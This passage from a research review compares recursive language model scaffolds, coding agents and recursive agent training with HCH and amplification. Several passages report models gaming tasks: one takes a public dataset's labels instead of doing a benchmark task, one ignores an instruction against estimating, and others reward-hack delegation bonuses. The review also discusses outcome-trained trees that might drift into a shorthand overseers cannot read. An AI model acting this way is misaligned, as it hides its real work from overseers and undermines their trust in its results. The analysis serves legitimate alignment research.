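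An RLM can also help when the input is short but the reasoning is long. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that each take many linked steps, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as an RLM given no advice on how to split the problems. Its score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess and from 53.6% to 86.7% in logic, but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. Chess and logic puzzles suit ordinary code, so much of the gain may have come from the REPL.

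### How close this design is to HCH

The scores above come from the standard setting, which is depth 1. Each child is a plain model call with no REPL, so only the root can delegate, as at level 1 of HCH. The published algorithm also allows deeper trees, because the function it gives the root starts another RLM.

In the GPT-5 runs, the nodes didn't share a policy either. The root was GPT-5, but the calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which Zhang and colleagues chose as a compromise between ability and cost. The low costs in the table partly reflect this choice. They also tested Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, using it for both the root and the calls. Its score rose from 36.0 to 48.0 on OOLONG and from 0.1 to 23.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, so the design can help even without a second model.

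In other ways an RLM is closer to HCH than the ten-line transit program is. The root can read some replies before writing its next question, and it stops when it judges that it has an answer. The variable `prompt` works much like a reference in strong HCH, because the root can pass around pieces of the contract without reading them. But a child at depth 1 gets the text itself, as in weak HCH.

Hugh decides for himself when to ask for help, but the scaffold's instructions to GPT-5 are to use model calls as much as possible. The same instructions led Qwen3-Coder to make thousands of calls for basic tasks, so Zhang and colleagues added a warning about the expense. Even with the warning, Qwen3-Coder at first planned a separate call for every line of one OOLONG list. It then ran code to classify only the first 1,000 of the list's 3,182 questions and based its answer on those. The answer was correct,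 although its instructions were to avoid estimating.

Unlike Hugh, the root of an RLM can use code to assemble an answer it never reads in full, such as the list of 8,515 pairs. It can also print a sample of the replies and change its code, which wasn't possible with the combining programs that Ought decided against. But in the run that produced those pairs, further inspection by the root made the result worse. Qwen3-Coder had the finished list in a variable, recomputed it five times, and then typed out a wrong answer instead of using the variable.

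### Coding agents that make no self-calls

In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary coding agent could do the same work. They put each long text in a file, gave OpenAI's Codex the file's location and the question, and let it choose how to work. Codex ran on GPT-5, as did the RLM in their tests. They took 200 random questions from all of OOLONG's synthetic part, which includes many kinds of list besides trivia questions.

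Codex scored 71.75%, the RLM 64.38% and GPT-5 alone 59.22%. Codex also cost the least, at $0.19 a question, compared with $0.92 for the RLM and $1.42 for GPT-5 alone, which had to read long texts in overlapping sections. On real transcripts, Codex scored 33.73% and the RLM 23.07%, but the RLM cost less. The two scored almost the same on Natural Questions, a test of looking up facts in Wikipedia.

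Codex did this without asking a model to classify each item. In one task, it received 1,772 pairs of sentences and had to find which user had the most contradictory pairs. It wrote a program to search for words like "no", "not" and "never", then examined the results and added rules for cases such as "only one". This is a crude way to recognise a contradiction, but it uses almost no compute per item.

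The result seems to conflict with the earlier table, where the RLM beat both coding agents on OOLONG. The two comparisons used different agents, and the choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. Keywords are a poor guide to whether a trivia question asks for a description or an entity, but they may work better on other lists in the benchmark, such as messages to mark as spam.

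RLMs can adapt their method to the task. GPT-5, running as an RLM, found the festival article with a keyword search. Cao and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that RLMs split every task in the same recursive way, whereas coding agents adapt. An RLM can also write the same rules that Codex wrote, but its instructions encourage it to call models instead, which cost more and worked less well on these questions. For factored cognition, this comparison means that a high score on OOLONG isn't by itself evidence that splitting the reasoning among copies helped.

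RLMs also showed no general advantage in two other tests. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. RLMs of depth 1 did much better than the plain models on complex tasks but worse on simple retrieval, where there is little to gain from splitting the text. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) compared an RLM with a plain coding agent on questions that draw on many documents at once, using the same small model for both. The RLM scored 27.4% and the agent 23.7% on one benchmark, and both scored 29.0% on the other.

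Theologitis and colleagues illustrate the failure with a question about whom Dracula killed in Bram Stoker's novel. A ship's captain writes in his log that he will tie his hands to the wheel, and a newspaper later reports an unnamed corpse lashed to the helm of a ship. The RLM didn't connect the two passages, so it missed the captain's death. Isolation makes such connections difficult because a node that reads only the newspaper report has no evidence that the corpse matters.

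Their own system, R3Con, summarises every document twice. The second time, the model can also see the first summaries of all the other documents. R3Con then organises the results into tables or other structures for a coding agent to search. It found all 13 victims and scored 70.6% and 37.4% on the two benchmarks. Its nodes are much less isolated than those of weak HCH, and developers fixed the order of the steps in advance.

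### When each child is a full agent

Codex doesn't delegate the items, and a default RLM delegates them to models without tools. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The root agent writes a script that launches many subagents in parallel, and each subagent can read files, run code and launch its own subagents, with a default limit of three levels. All the agents run on the same model. This design is closer to HCH than a default RLM is, because every agent above the depth limit can delegate.

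On the synthetic part of OOLONG, the system scored 81.36% with GPT-5 and 89.77% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Codex scored 71.75% and the RLM scored 64.38%. Lumer and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, describe the comparison of these two scores with the GPT-5 result as controlled, and attribute the gain to the scaffold.

The comparison is not fully controlled, because the researchers who tested the new system copied the scores of Codex and the RLM from Cao and colleagues instead of running those systems again. They say that all the systems faced the same 199 questions, but Cao and colleagues describe a sample of 200. Their texts also averaged 629,000 tokens, compared with 536,000 in Cao and colleagues' paper. Longer texts are generally harder, so the difference may have lowered the new system's score. They give a margin of error of 4.2 to 14.8 points for the gain over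 Codex, but this range leaves out the uncertainty in Codex's own score, which also comes from a sample.

It's also unclear what caused the gain. Running code is the central step of the RLM loop, but they say that RLMs can't do it. Their system made an extra model call to put each answer into the right format, and its subagents could search the web, which is a concern because the benchmark's data is public. They write in one place that the root launched subagents for every question, and in another that it sometimes answered directly. They didn't test the effect of individual features or measure the cost. The result is fair evidence that this system does better than Codex on OOLONG, but weak evidence that making every child a full agent is the reason.

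The score also falls as texts get longer. With GPT-5, it averaged about 93% for texts of up to 64,000 tokens and about 66% for longer ones, even though such a scaffold is mainly meant for long texts.

### Newer models with and without a scaffold

Newer models can do more of this work without a scaffold. Bertsch and colleagues report that, without one, GPT-5 scored 46.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.4% on OOLONG's synthetic part at 128,000 tokens. But both models still suffer from context rot, since their scores fell from 85.6% and 90.9% at 8,000 tokens.

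In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on OOLONG's trivia questions with texts of up to a million tokens. Judging by the gains they report, the model averaged about 46% alone, compared with 70.3% inside Claude Code and 74.8% inside Volt, a coding agent made by their own company. At the longest lengths the model alone fell below 20%, and Claude Code added 47 points at a million tokens. Claude Code added 13 points even at 8,000 tokens, which Opus 4.6 can easily read at once. Stronger models have come out since, so models alone probably score higher now.

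In Volt, the model uses a single tool that runs one prompt on every item in a file, in separate calls, and retries any that fail, so it doesn't need to write code that calls a model on each item. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that this is more reliable than having the model write a new loop each time, but they didn't run an RLM for comparison.

Volt also has a rule to stop subagents from passing tasks on unchanged, as a copy of Hugh could do with his question. Before a subagent can hand a task to another subagent, it has to state which part it will keep, and the scaffold refuses if it keeps nothing. Ehrlich and Blackman say this guarantees that the chain of delegation ends. That depends on the statement being true and on the remaining task shrinking by more than a trivial amount each time.

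Their experiment also showed that a model can answer a benchmark task without classifying the questions in it. In one run, Opus 4.6 wrote that all 3,182 questions matched a public dataset and took the count from that dataset's labels. Ehrlich and Blackman left out every task where they saw signs of this. Including those tasks shrinks Volt's lead over Claude Code from 4.5 points to 2.3. They had no record of the model's reasoning when it ran without a scaffold, so they couldn't remove such answers from those scores.

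## What changes when a recursive model is trained on outcomes?

GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder were not specially trained to run as RLMs. The scaffold's instructions described the REPL and the model calls, and the models worked out the rest. Researchers have since trained models to delegate, either by imitation training on records of good runs or by outcome training. Both methods can raise scores. But Hugh's machine imitates Hugh, so only imitation training resembles HCH in this respect, and only if the model copies a person.

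### Copying a larger model's runs

Zhang and colleagues trained the first model made for this role, RLM-Qwen3-8B, by having the small Qwen3-8B imitate the larger Qwen3-Coder. They ran Qwen3-Coder as an RLM three times on each of 750 long-document tasks. They threw out runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, and then any turns too long for Qwen3-8B's context window, which left about 1,000 runs. They trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce each remaining turn, given everything that came before it. Qwen3-Coder had often confused the two commands for giving a final answer, so they corrected these mistakes with a script before training.

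The training covered only the root's turns. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a child gets an ordinary request, which a general-purpose model can already handle, and that the hard part is using the REPL and recognizing when a call would help. RLM-Qwen3-8B beat the untrained Qwen3-8B in the same scaffold by a median of 28.3% over four benchmarks, and its runs were more than three times as fast. The training tasks were unrelated to the benchmarks, so the model probably learned general habits of running an RLM.

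The small model was copying another model, Qwen3-Coder, rather than a person. Its training data was also partly selected by outcome, because the filter kept only runs that scored above zero. But the filter could only choose among things Qwen3-Coder had already done, while outcome training can reinforce a strategy that no teacher showed the model.

### Recursive Agent Optimization

In Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), the method that Gandhi and colleagues used to train their recursive agents, one model runs at every node and learns from its work at all of them. The model attempts each task eight times, and each attempt can grow into a tree of copies. Every node in every tree then gets a reward:

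reward = *s* + λ × (average *s* of the node's direct children)

Here *s* is the node's own success, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. A node with no children gets no bonus. Suppose λ is 0.4, and a root answers correctly after launching three children, two of which succeed. Its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. If its own answer had been wrong, its reward would have been about 0.27. If the children launched none of their own, the two that succeeded each get 1 and the one that failed gets 0.

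Training makes a node's actions more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. The baseline is the average reward of the roots in the other attempts at the same task. If there were three other attempts, whose roots got 1.4, 0.2 and 0, the baseline would be 0.53. The reward of the root in the example would then be 0.73 above the baseline, those of the two successful children 0.47 above it, and that of the failed child 0.53 below it. The children share the root's baseline because each attempt produces different subtasks, so there is no closer match to compare them with. As a result, a child with an easy subtask will usually beat the baseline even if its actions aren't especially good.

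A tree can have far more nodes at the lower levels than at the top, and the lower nodes could dominate training. RAO therefore gives each level the same total weight. If a batch has 10 roots and 90 children, each root has a weight of 5 and each child about 0.56, so each level adds up to 50.

Measuring *s* is easy if a program can verify the subtask, for example by checking whether an agent made the item it was asked to make. Otherwise, another language model can judge the result. If there is no judge, every node can get the root's score.

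### Three benchmarks

Gandhi and colleagues trained a recursive agent and a single agent for each of three benchmarks. TextCraft-Synth is a harder version of the crafting game TextCraft, with invented items and recipes. Oolong-Real consists of questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. DeepDive's questions require a chain of web searches. One leads from a Southeast Asian kingdom to its last ruler, then to a legend, and finally to the release year of a film about the legend.

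| Benchmark | Single agent | Recursive agent | Time on tasks both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, 8,000-token window | 24% | 95% | 7 s against 10 s |
| TextCraft-Synth, 256,000-token window | 73% | 96% | 36 s against 20 s |
| Oolong-Real | 20.3 | 32.0 | 13 s against 175 s |
| DeepDive (50 questions) | 24% | 40% | 13 s against 233 s |

The time column gives the single agent first, and for Oolong-Real it covers the tasks on which both agents scored above zero. The TextCraft-Synth row is the best evidence that recursion did more than make up for a small context window, because 256,000 tokens is enough for every task in it. Both agents trained only on medium tasks. On hard ones, the single agent solved 20% and the recursive agent solved 88%. The DeepDive result is weaker evidence, because the 16-point difference is only eight questions.

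Many crafting subtasks are independent, and the recursive agent ran 84% of its crafting calls in parallel. On DeepDive, it could run only 1.6% of its calls in parallel because each search depended on the one before. On an easier task, finding one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

The depth of the trees also varied with the task. On TextCraft-Synth, the agents trained with a limit of six levels of delegation, but went as deep as ten on hard tasks when the limit was raised. Nearly all successful runs on Oolong-Real had a depth of 1, because splitting the transcript once was enough. On DeepDive, the average depth was 2.9 for questions that both agents solved and 4, the most the scaffold allowed, for questions that only the recursive agent solved. Varying the depth in this way is closer to Hugh's judgement about when to split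 a question than a fixed counter is, though the model learned to do it from scores.

However, the crafting agents were less isolated than copies of Hugh. They shared one inventory, so a child's planks were immediately available to its parent. They were also told that delegating was "highly recommended", so training wasn't the only reason they delegated.

### When the reward teaches the wrong lesson

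To see which parts of RAO mattered, Gandhi and colleagues trained four versions on medium TextCraft-Synth tasks for 100 steps. The model trained with the full method solved 89%, and the one trained without depth weighting solved 75%. When every node got the root's reward instead of its own, the model solved 79% with depth weighting and 61% without it.

In another test, a parent got a bonus for each child that succeeded, instead of one based on the share of children that succeeded. The model began launching many children on easy, unnecessary tasks. Training steps took longer and longer, and after step 40 the success rate fell sharply. The original bonus can't exceed λ however many children a parent launches, and training with it stayed stable.

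*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot dealt with the same problem when it trained its model Kimi K2.5. The model's root agent, the orchestrator, can launch up to 100 subagents at once, according to Kimi's web page. Early in training, the orchestrator gets a small reward for launching subagents, because otherwise it may end up doing everything itself. But that reward encourages it to launch subagents with nothing useful to do, so it gets another reward when subagents finish their subtasks. Both rewards shrink to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator is rewarded only for the quality of the final result.

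Moonshot also limited the number of steps in each run's longest branch, rather than the total across all branches. If the orchestrator spends one step launching three subagents that take 4, 9 and 5 steps, this counts as 10 steps, so adding another subagent saves time only if it shortens the longest branch.

Unlike RAO, Moonshot's method trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies from an earlier stage of training. The Kimi team says it froze them because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did. The orchestrator and its helpers therefore run different policies, which departs from HCH on the first requirement. On broad web searches, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. These figures don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having helpers.

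It is hard to know how common such training is. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, found that among the industrial systems it covered, only Kimi K2.5 had a developer that openly reported training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues put question marks beside Claude Code and Codex in their comparison. Outsiders therefore can't say how much outcome training has shaped the way the most widely used coding agents delegate.

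### From short tasks to long ones

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) explains why a model trained on short tasks might handle much longer ones if it runs as an RLM. An input is in-distribution if it resembles what a model already handles well. A run is *locally* in-distribution if every model call gets such an input, even though the task as a whole is new.

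Imagine a model that has learned to count a buyer's duties in 30-page contracts by writing a loop that makes a child call about each clause. In a 900-page contract, the loop runs more times, but each child call still receives one clause and the root call receives a length and a few sample replies, so none of the calls gets unusual input. A model that reads the contract directly gets 600,000 tokens at once, which may be unlike anything in its training.

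To test the idea, they used reinforcement learning to train the same model, Qwen3-30B, with several scaffolds and with none. They trained it on short versions of six kinds of task, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a scaffold, the model often got the highest scores in training but did much worse on the long versions. The RLM learned more slowly, but its scores on long tasks stayed close to its scores on short ones. An agent that could write code but couldn't call models also did well when code alone could solve the task, as in following links through a graph, but not when each item needed judgement.

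The RLM's training also carried over to other subjects. After training on lists of trivia questions, it got better at answering questions about much longer lists of messages, some of them spam. The root could use the same plan and delegate the unfamiliar part to its child calls.

The upper end of the range, 64 times, comes from a single task and depends on the model's instructions. The model had to find the right one of several similar passages, and its instructions included detailed advice on how to plan and delegate. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments without this advice, most results hardly changed, but on this task the model learned a method that didn't work on long texts.

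### What reinforcement learning did to delegation

Two models trained on the short tasks were then tested as RLMs on eight harder benchmarks that required different plans. The table also includes models trained on synthetic tasks.

| Model, running as an RLM | Average score | Runs with any model calls | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 15.3 | 49.5% | 697 |
| + reinforcement learning, short tasks | 22.3 | 35.8% | 417 |
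| + reinforcement learning, synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 55.9% | 1,031 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.1 | 43.2% | 87 |
| + reinforcement learning, short tasks | 48.5 | 42.4% | 214 |
| + reinforcement learning, synthetic tasks | 52.9 | 45.2% | 27 |
| RLM-27B (imitation, synthetic tasks) | 58.5 | 97.4% | 99 |

Reinforcement learning on short tasks made the weaker model, Qwen3-30B, delegate less and rely on ordinary code instead, probably because its attempts at delegation had seldom worked. Its average score rose by seven points, but only matched the 22.6 that the same model scored when reading the text directly. The stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, learned to spread its work over more calls. The same kind of training can therefore lead to more delegation or less, depending on what already works for the model.

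Zhang and colleagues then tried to teach the model better plans. For each benchmark, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 some public examples from outside the test set and records of the untrained model's runs. Claude proposed a program for solving such tasks and invented new tasks, with different content, that the same program would solve. An RLM then worked through the invented tasks with the program as a hint, and the researchers kept the runs that passed their checks. In some of these tasks, the scaffold returned prepared answers instead of running the child calls, since the purpose was to teach the root what to ask.

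RLM-27B is Qwen3.8-27B trained to imitate about 9,500 of these runs, roughly 85% of them root runs and the rest children's. It needed 6.5 turns per task instead of 18.4. Its score on LooGLE, a benchmark of very long documents, rose from 51.4 to 82.0, but its score on BrowseComp-Plus stayed at about 65. Claude designed the plans with these benchmarks in mind, so the average score is weak evidence of how well RLM-27B would do on an unrelated kind of task.

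The last two rows of the table give the most direct comparison between the two kinds of training, because both models started from Qwen3.8-27B and practised on the same families of invented tasks. The model that imitated runs based on Claude's plans delegated in almost every run, while the one trained on outcomes, without hints, delegated in fewer than half. The missing hints may explain much of the gap, but we would also expect this result if imitation passes on a teacher's way of working and outcome training doesn't.

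### Training a model to hand over the rest

RLM-27B could make calls, but it didn't use deeper recursion unprompted. Zhang and colleagues took 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and joined them into random chains of four. The model got each new task only after solving the previous one, with two attempts at each. If a chain were no harder than four separate tasks, the model should have finished at least 90% of the chains. It finished 55.2%, working through all four tasks in a single context that filled up with material from the earlier ones.

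A better plan would be to solve one task and then launch a fresh RLM, which does the same with the rest. As in a well-behaved version of HCH, each copy passes on a smaller problem than it received, so the recursion ends. The rate fell to 47.2% when the researchers only suggested this plan in the prompt, but rose to 77.5% when they trained the model on examples of it.

This was also imitation training, and it helped only a model that could already do the separate tasks. Plain Qwen3.8-27B solved those tasks 57.7% of the time, and the share of chains it finished fell from 19.3% by default to 9.9% after the same recursion training.

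### What the person would say, or what scores

Christiano describes two buildable versions of HCH. HCHᴾ predicts what a person would say, while max-HCHᴬ produces whatever the person scores highest. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyzes what the corresponding kinds of training would produce.

Imitative amplification is iterated amplification in which the model, M, learns to copy the person's answers. Those answers are F(M) in HCH's definition, so training with unlimited data, model capacity and time would end at M = F(M), which is HCH. This is attractive because every judgement in the resulting tree is one that some person would have made, and people can choose that person and their instructions.

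In approval-based amplification, M instead learns to give whatever answer the person, with M's help, would rate most highly. In general this doesn't lead to HCH. According to Hubinger, it leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, where each model is trained to give answers that a person consulting an earlier model would rate highly. The models might come up with good ideas that no person would have had, since people are often better at recognising a good idea than at thinking of one. But the models might also learn to write convincing nonsense, so Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that such a tree is safe. The limit can still be HCH if the person's rating measures only how close the model's answer is to what the person would have said before seeing it, because training on approval then amounts to imitation.

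A person in HCH could ask copies for a thousand possible answers and pick the most persuasive. This risks selecting persuasive nonsense, as training on outcomes does, even without a training reward. HCH is safer than a model trained on outcomes only if the people in it know not to do this, or do it carefully.

RAO and Kimi's method are further from HCH than approval-based amplification is, because no person rates the answers. In RAO, a program checks whether an item is in the inventory, or GPT-5-mini judges a child's work. OpenAI's training on book summaries was closer to Hubinger's description, since people judged the results.

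Suppose a developer trained the transit tree on outcomes, rewarding it for choosing the design that a panel of engineers preferred. A person interested in cost would ask how much each design costs to maintain. The trained model might instead ask which design an engineer would like more, because that question leads to a better score. It might also start wording its questions in a shorthand that only its copies read correctly. The reward would not discourage this, and the shorthand could develop more easily in a method like RAO, where parents and children change together. It would be harder to develop with Kimi's frozen subagents, because they don't learn along with the orchestrator.

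Nobody has reported a shorthand of this kind in these systems. The experiments do show models changing how they delegate to score higher. For example, a model given a bonus for each successful child filled its tree with pointless work. Gandhi and colleagues saw something similar in the single agent for Oolong-Real. It couldn't fit a transcript into its context window during training, so it learned to search for patterns of words, which was quick and often wrong but still earned some reward.

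### Does a reward at every node keep the tree close to HCH?

One reply is that RAO limits this drift by rewarding each node for its own task. A child rewarded only with the root's score would do best to return whatever made the root's answer score well, even if that didn't answer its parent's question. Rewarding the child for its own task gives it a reason to answer that question. This is close to Ought's view that a worker should have the clear job of helping the node that asked, and OpenAI similarly scored each part of its book summaries separately. A local reward may also keep subtasks readable, since a judge can't score a task it can't understand.

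The reply is convincing about the children's answers, at least when the check is reliable. If GPT-5-mini is the judge, a child can gain by persuading it, so the problem of gamed approval recurs at the child's level. The reply is less convincing about the choice of subquestions, which HCH leaves to Hugh's judgement. A parent's reward depends on whether it succeeds and, with the bonus, on whether its children do, but not on whether it asks what a sensible person would ask. The bonus slightly favours easy questions, because a parent that fails at its own task can still collect 0.4 by asking something trivial. Gandhi and colleagues used no bonus on two of their three benchmarks, which removes that incentive, but the parent's questions are still judged by results.

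None of these papers compares a model's subquestions with a person's, so we don't know how far the subquestions have drifted in practice. Gandhi and colleagues measured success, time, tokens and depth. Zhang and colleagues came closest in the November study. They checked how similar the root's turns on long tasks were to its successful turns in training, and whether its children labelled items correctly. Those checks show that the model kept its own habits, which might never have been much like a person's.

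There is some reason to expect the drift to be small so far, because the models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and the experiments on text length lasted at most 150 training steps. Companies can train their models for far longer. A simple test would be to give a trained root's subquestions to people, or to a model from before the outcome training. If they could answer as well as the root's own copies do, the subquestions would at least still make sense to someone else. To learn whether people would have asked the same subquestions, researchers would also need to have people split the same tasks themselves.

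## Who chooses better subquestions, the developer or the model?

In HCH, Hugh chooses his own subquestions, so a program whose developer chooses them departs from HCH. How much this matters depends on the question. Suppose someone asks how many duties a contract puts on the buyer. If Hugh would ask about one clause at a time, a developer's fixed loop over the clauses gives the same tree of subquestions. But if he would first ask whether the contract defines "duty" in an unusual way, the loop leaves out that subquestion.

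A model that writes its own subquestions can include one about the definition. It can also omit it, or split the question so badly that it would have done better without splitting it at all. In 2026, researchers tried several ways of dividing the choice of subquestions between the developer and the model, from written advice to a recursion that the model can't change.

### Advice for an RLM that splits badly

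The LongCoT-mini benchmark has 500 problems, many of them built from subproblems that feed into one another. GPT-5.2 did better overall as an RLM than alone, but much worse in mathematics and computer science. Motwani and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had seen similar failures and concluded that RLMs would need training for such problems.

Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, read through the runs and found simpler causes. In most cases, the RLM had attacked a mathematics or computer science subproblem by brute force, with code that ran until it timed out. Sometimes it did send subproblems to other model calls, but it rarely checked the answers. They asked Claude Code to study the runs and write some hints. The hints are the same for every problem and set out a procedure for the root:

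1. Have one model call copy out each subproblem word for word and list which others it depends on.
2. Send out every subproblem whose inputs are ready, together with the earlier answers it needs.
3. Check each answer before using it, for example by asking again in different words.
4. Build the final answer from the stored answers.

The root must not do any mathematics itself or write code that does. Zhang and colleagues also gave similar hints to GPT-5.2 without the RLM scaffold. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

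| Method | All | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The hints improved the RLM in every subject. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 did slightly better with hints and no self-calls, so the plan may have mattered more there than having fresh copies carry it out. In the other four subjects, hints made GPT-5.2 worse when it made no self-calls. Zhang and Khattab's explanation is that a model can know the right split and still lose track of it in one long chain of thought. Khot and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-3 failed when it had to write out a whole recursive procedure in one chain.

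The 65.6% probably overstates how much the hints would help on new problems, because Claude Code wrote the hints after reading failed runs on the same benchmark. The RLM also has little to invent, because many LongCoT problems already spell out their subproblems and the model only has to find them and put them in order.

### Are the models mismanaged geniuses?

Zhang and Khattab present this result as an example of what they call the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis, that language models are better than we think and the way we use them holds them back. *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, 2026) argues more boldly that models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities. A short version of the hints describes the root's helper as "genius-level".

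Good evidence supports a narrow version of the hypothesis, that models can often do the steps once someone else has chosen them. Zhou and colleagues found this with least-to-most prompting, and Parsel's results fit it too. The general version is harder to test, because one can blame any failure on a bad plan. Even with hints, the RLM failed on about two thirds of the mathematics problems. To learn whether the plan or the model was at fault, someone would have to give the model each subproblem with the correct inputs and count how many it solves.

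In this case the better manager was also a model, but it had seen how earlier attempts went wrong. Zhang and Khattab think people's intuitions about how to run an RLM are probably not the best possible, but still work better than what the strongest models choose unprompted. They hope RLMs will eventually find splits that work much better and that people don't understand. Such a program might be very capable, but it would be further from HCH, where a person thinks of every subquestion.

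### Teaching by example

Even without hints, an RLM doesn't choose its subquestions entirely by itself, because the standard instructions for GPT-5 include worked examples. In one, the model goes through a book section by section and keeps notes. In another, it cuts a long text into ten pieces and asks the same question about each. These examples split the text but not the question, so they show a narrower form of decomposition than Hugh's.

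Zhang and colleagues varied the example runs in GPT-5's instructions and recorded the first split it tried on OOLONG. GPT-5 chose better first splits and got higher scores when it had examples, even ones unrelated to the task. It often recovered from a bad first split, but a good one still made a correct final answer more likely.

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes a system, DOLORES, that relies on such examples. For each of four benchmarks, the researchers made up two or three typical tasks, talked through how they would solve them, and turned their reasoning into 5 to 10 short programs. One task is about volleyball courts in "the City by the Bay". Its program uses a plain model call to work out that this means San Francisco, a self-call to list the courts, and ordinary code to pick the one with the most tie-breaks. DOLORES gets these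 programs in its instructions and writes new ones for each task. Each self-call starts another copy that can split its own task in the same way.

DOLORES beat an RLM and three other designs in 11 of 12 comparisons, although most of the scores were low. With Qwen3-32B, it scored 36.9% on PhantomWiki, a set of questions about an invented world, compared with 16.0% for the RLM. DOLORES used 12.9 times as many tokens on average. The researchers let the best of the other designs on each benchmark use about as many tokens by running it many times and taking a majority vote, but this hardly changed its score.

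The examples accounted for most of DOLORES's success. Without them, its scores with Qwen3-32B fell by 70% on average, putting it behind the RLM on all four benchmarks. When the researchers replaced the examples with a written explanation of how to split tasks, DOLORES did even worse. A suggestion in the prompt had also failed with RLM-27B, while training on examples had worked. The RLM in this comparison didn't have examples written for each benchmark, so the results are better evidence for tailored examples than for the rest of DOLORES's design.

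Of the methods in this section, DOLORES comes closest to having a person choose the subquestions, because the model imitates how people split similar tasks. But it can't handle a new field that needs very different splits until somebody writes new examples. That person has to understand the models and the scaffold as well as the field.

### Fixing the recursion in the scaffold

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, would leave the model much less choice. They object that the code an RLM writes may crash, make far too many calls or never finish. Their system, Lambda-RLM, also stores the text in a REPL, but the model writes no code:

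1. The model gets the text's length and first 500 characters, and picks one of six task types, such as search, summary or comparing pairs.
2. If the whole text fits in the context window, the model answers directly.
3. Otherwise, an ordinary program looks up the plan for that task type and calculates how finely to cut the text.
4. The program cuts the text, cuts the pieces again until they are small enough, runs the model on each of the smallest pieces, and combines the replies, usually with ordinary code.

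If each cut makes *k* pieces and the model can take pieces of up to τ tokens, a text of *n* tokens needs *d* levels of cutting, where *d* is log*ₖ*(*n*/τ) rounded up. In the basic design, this takes *kᵈ* + 1 model calls, including the one that picks the task type. For example, a program that halves the 600,000-token contract until no piece is over 100,000 tokens needs three levels, which gives eight pieces of 75,000 tokens and nine calls.

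Roy and colleagues define this procedure as a fixed point, with an equation of the same form as HCH's M = F(M). But F here is a rule for cutting text and merging answers, whereas in HCH it is Hugh's judgement. Using a rule lets the developer know before a run that it will end and about how much it will cost, but doesn't guarantee that the answer will be right. Roy and colleagues argue that accuracy falls only slowly as texts get longer, but this doesn't follow if every piece matters, because each extra piece is another chance for an error.

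They compared Lambda-RLM with a standard RLM and with direct model calls, using nine open-weight models and four tasks. They didn't include a coding agent such as Codex, which had beaten the RLM in Cao and colleagues' tests. Lambda-RLM beat the RLM in all 12 comparisons with the weakest models and in 11 of 12 with medium ones, but in only 6 of 12 with the strongest. With the small Qwen3-8B, Lambda-RLM averaged 35.7% and the RLM averaged 13.8%. With Llama-3.1-405B, the averages were 57.9% and 55.3%. This pattern makes sense if weak models struggle mainly with writing the code.

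However, the size of the gains is hard to trust. Five of the nine models have context windows of 128,000 tokens, and the texts in three of the four tasks were about that long or shorter. Step 2 should therefore have sent most of these texts straight to those models, giving the same result as a direct call. Yet with Llama-3.3-70B, Lambda-RLM scored 61.2% on OOLONG, while direct calls scored 34.8%.

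Lossless Context Management, the design behind the coding agent Volt, fixes less in advance. Ehrlich and Blackman compare the loops that an RLM writes to GOTO, an old programming command that can jump to any point in a program. Programmers largely replaced it with simpler, less flexible structures that were easier to get right. In Volt, the scaffold runs the loop and checks the format of each reply. The model still writes the question to ask about each item, so it keeps the choice of subquestion, which HCH gives to Hugh.

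Claude Code has to work out for itself how to divide a long text. It scored slightly higher than Volt at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but Volt led overall because it scored higher at every length from 32,000 tokens up, by as much as 12.6 points. Both used the same models, so this is some evidence that a scaffold runs long loops more reliably than a model does, although the baselines didn't include an RLM.

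### Which tasks suit a fixed split?

A fixed split works best when all questions of a given kind can be divided in the same way. For example, every OOLONG-Pairs task can be solved by labeling each item and then forming the pairs with code. This is one of the plans Lambda-RLM can choose from, and Lambda-RLM beat the RLM on OOLONG-Pairs with all nine models. With Llama-3.1-405B, this was the only one of the four tasks that Lambda-RLM won, by 64.3% to 42.7%, and its higher average with that model depends entirely on this result.

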